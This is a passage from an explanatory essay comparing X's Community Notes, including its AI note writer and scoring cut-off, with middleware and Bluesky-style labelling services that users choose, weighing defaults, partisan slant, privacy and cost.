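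According to Miller and colleagues, X's Community Writer uses only the public connection and has the same quotas as everyone else, which rise from 10 notes a day for a newcomer to 500 for a writer whose notes do well. X has published the tool's code and prompts. It also publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can see which posts its accounts cover, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the AI share of the notes. A slant towards one party would therefore be easier to detect here than in a private classifier. There is no evidence of such a slant so far.

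### Who can change the rules

X still controls the scoring code and the cut-off. If it raised the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.45, the note in the third row of the table, with 15 approvals out of 20, would disappear. The company could also change the penalties or the test that decides whose ratings count.

But such a change would be hard to hide. De and colleagues ran the main part of X's published scoring code on the entire history of ratings in under 24 hours. Anyone who repeats this can compare the scores with the notes that X shows. Truong and colleagues note that Meta and TikTok use the same core algorithm but don't share their data or code with outsiders. Users of those platforms therefore have to trust that the raters decide which notes appear.

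### Labellers that users choose

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, argued in his 2019 essay *Protocols, Not Platforms* that social media should work more like email, where a shared technical standard lets people on different services write to each other. Companies would compete to offer apps and filters, and a person who disliked one filter could switch without losing their contacts.

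In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed a version for existing platforms. The group doubted that breaking up Facebook or Google would help, because people gather where their friends already are. It wanted independent companies to supply middleware, software that sits between the platform and the user. These companies could rank and filter the whole feed or, in a lighter version, only add labels. The group's main concern was that someone could misuse the platforms' power over public debate, whether or not the present owners did. Its proposal is therefore the closest to the argument for concern set out at the start.

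Bluesky has put much of this into practice. The social network grew out of a project that Twitter funded, and Masnick later joined its board. Since March 2024 anyone has been able to run a labelling service on it that gives posts or accounts tags such as "rude" or "screenshot from X". Users who subscribe to a service choose, for each tag, whether the app hides the item, covers it with a warning or ignores the tag. Blacksky, a project for Black users, runs its own moderation service, which could avoid mistakes like those Chance and Chang found with reclaimed slurs.

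It is unclear how many people use these services, because Bluesky keeps subscriptions in private settings where outsiders can't count them. Leonhard Balduf and colleagues mapped the network in spring 2024 and found only a few dozen working services, though these had existed for just weeks.

Users can also get labels from people they trust without the platform's help. The computer scientists Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and David Karger built a browser extension that lets people mark any page or post as accurate or inaccurate and see marks from sources they have chosen. They tested it with 32 people for two weeks, which is enough to show that the tool works but not to tell whether many people would install it.

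### Objections to user choice

Most people never change default settings, so the default labeller keeps most of its power. Suppose that 95 percent of users never pick another service. If the default service hides an author with 100,000 followers, she can no longer reach about 95,000 of them. If a service chosen by 2 percent of users hides her, she can no longer reach about 2,000. Bluesky's official app always applies the company's own labels, so users can avoid them only by switching to another app. Email, which Masnick uses as his model, has the same weakness. Anyone can choose a provider, but the filters of a few large companies still matter enough that political parties fight over them.

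Groups may also choose labelling services that favour their own side. A service that marks only one party's falsehoods would appeal to the other party's supporters, who would then see none of their own side's falsehoods marked. Rival labellers correct each other only when readers see both, and people who pick one service that agrees with them won't. Defenders of middleware can reply that people already choose partisan newspapers, and that a reader who picked a slanted labeller at least knows that she did. This reasonably answers the concern about misuse, because the slant is no secret, but it doesn't help people who end up believing more falsehoods.

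The legal scholar Daphne Keller, who is sympathetic to the idea, raised problems of privacy and cost in 2021. To label someone's Facebook feed, a service would have to read it, including posts that friends had shared only with friends and never agreed to let the service see. Bluesky mostly avoids the privacy problem because its posts are public, and a browser extension could avoid it by doing all its checks on the user's own computer. Neither approach helps much with private posts in a phone app.

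Labeling services can now afford software more easily than human reviewers. Suppose a service checks a million posts a day at a hundredth of a cent each, or $100 a day. If authors dispute 1 post in 1,000 and each dispute takes a person two minutes, the service also needs four or five full-time reviewers, and more if it covers many languages. A volunteer group would struggle to pay them. It might cut costs by renting the same model as its rivals, but users would then get the same mistakes whichever service they chose.

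### Which route works when nobody changes a setting

Once raters approve a Community Note, readers don't have to opt in to see it. It appears for everyone, including people who would never have subscribed to a fact-checker. For the large majority of users, who keep the default settings, bridging therefore spreads the power to label more widely than middleware does.

Middleware does more to remove the single point of control for people who use it. If X slants its writer or raises its cut-off, users can complain, but they can't take their followers and ratings to another company. Users of an independent labelling service can drop it the same day, and its failure affects only them.

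The two systems also fail on different posts. Community Notes failed on the Los Angeles vote claim because raters could not agree. A person who subscribed to a fact-checker's labels could have seen a correction within hours, whatever partisans on X thought of it, but those most inclined to believe the claim were the least likely to subscribe. A system that shows nothing when the sides disagree is safer than one that labels the post anyway if the main concern is misuse, but worse if the main concern is election rumours.

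A platform could both show bridged notes to everybody and let users add labellers of their own. To weaken the default, it could make new users pick a labeller when they sign up, much as EU law now makes phones offer a choice of browser. The company would still decide which labellers to list, unless a regulator did.

Community Notes also gives volunteers control only over the labels that readers can see. X's own software hid Danny Mekić's account from search without a vote by volunteers. Bluesky gives users more of this power, since they can also replace the feed that ranks the posts they see. Users who never replace it see whatever the company's own feed selects.
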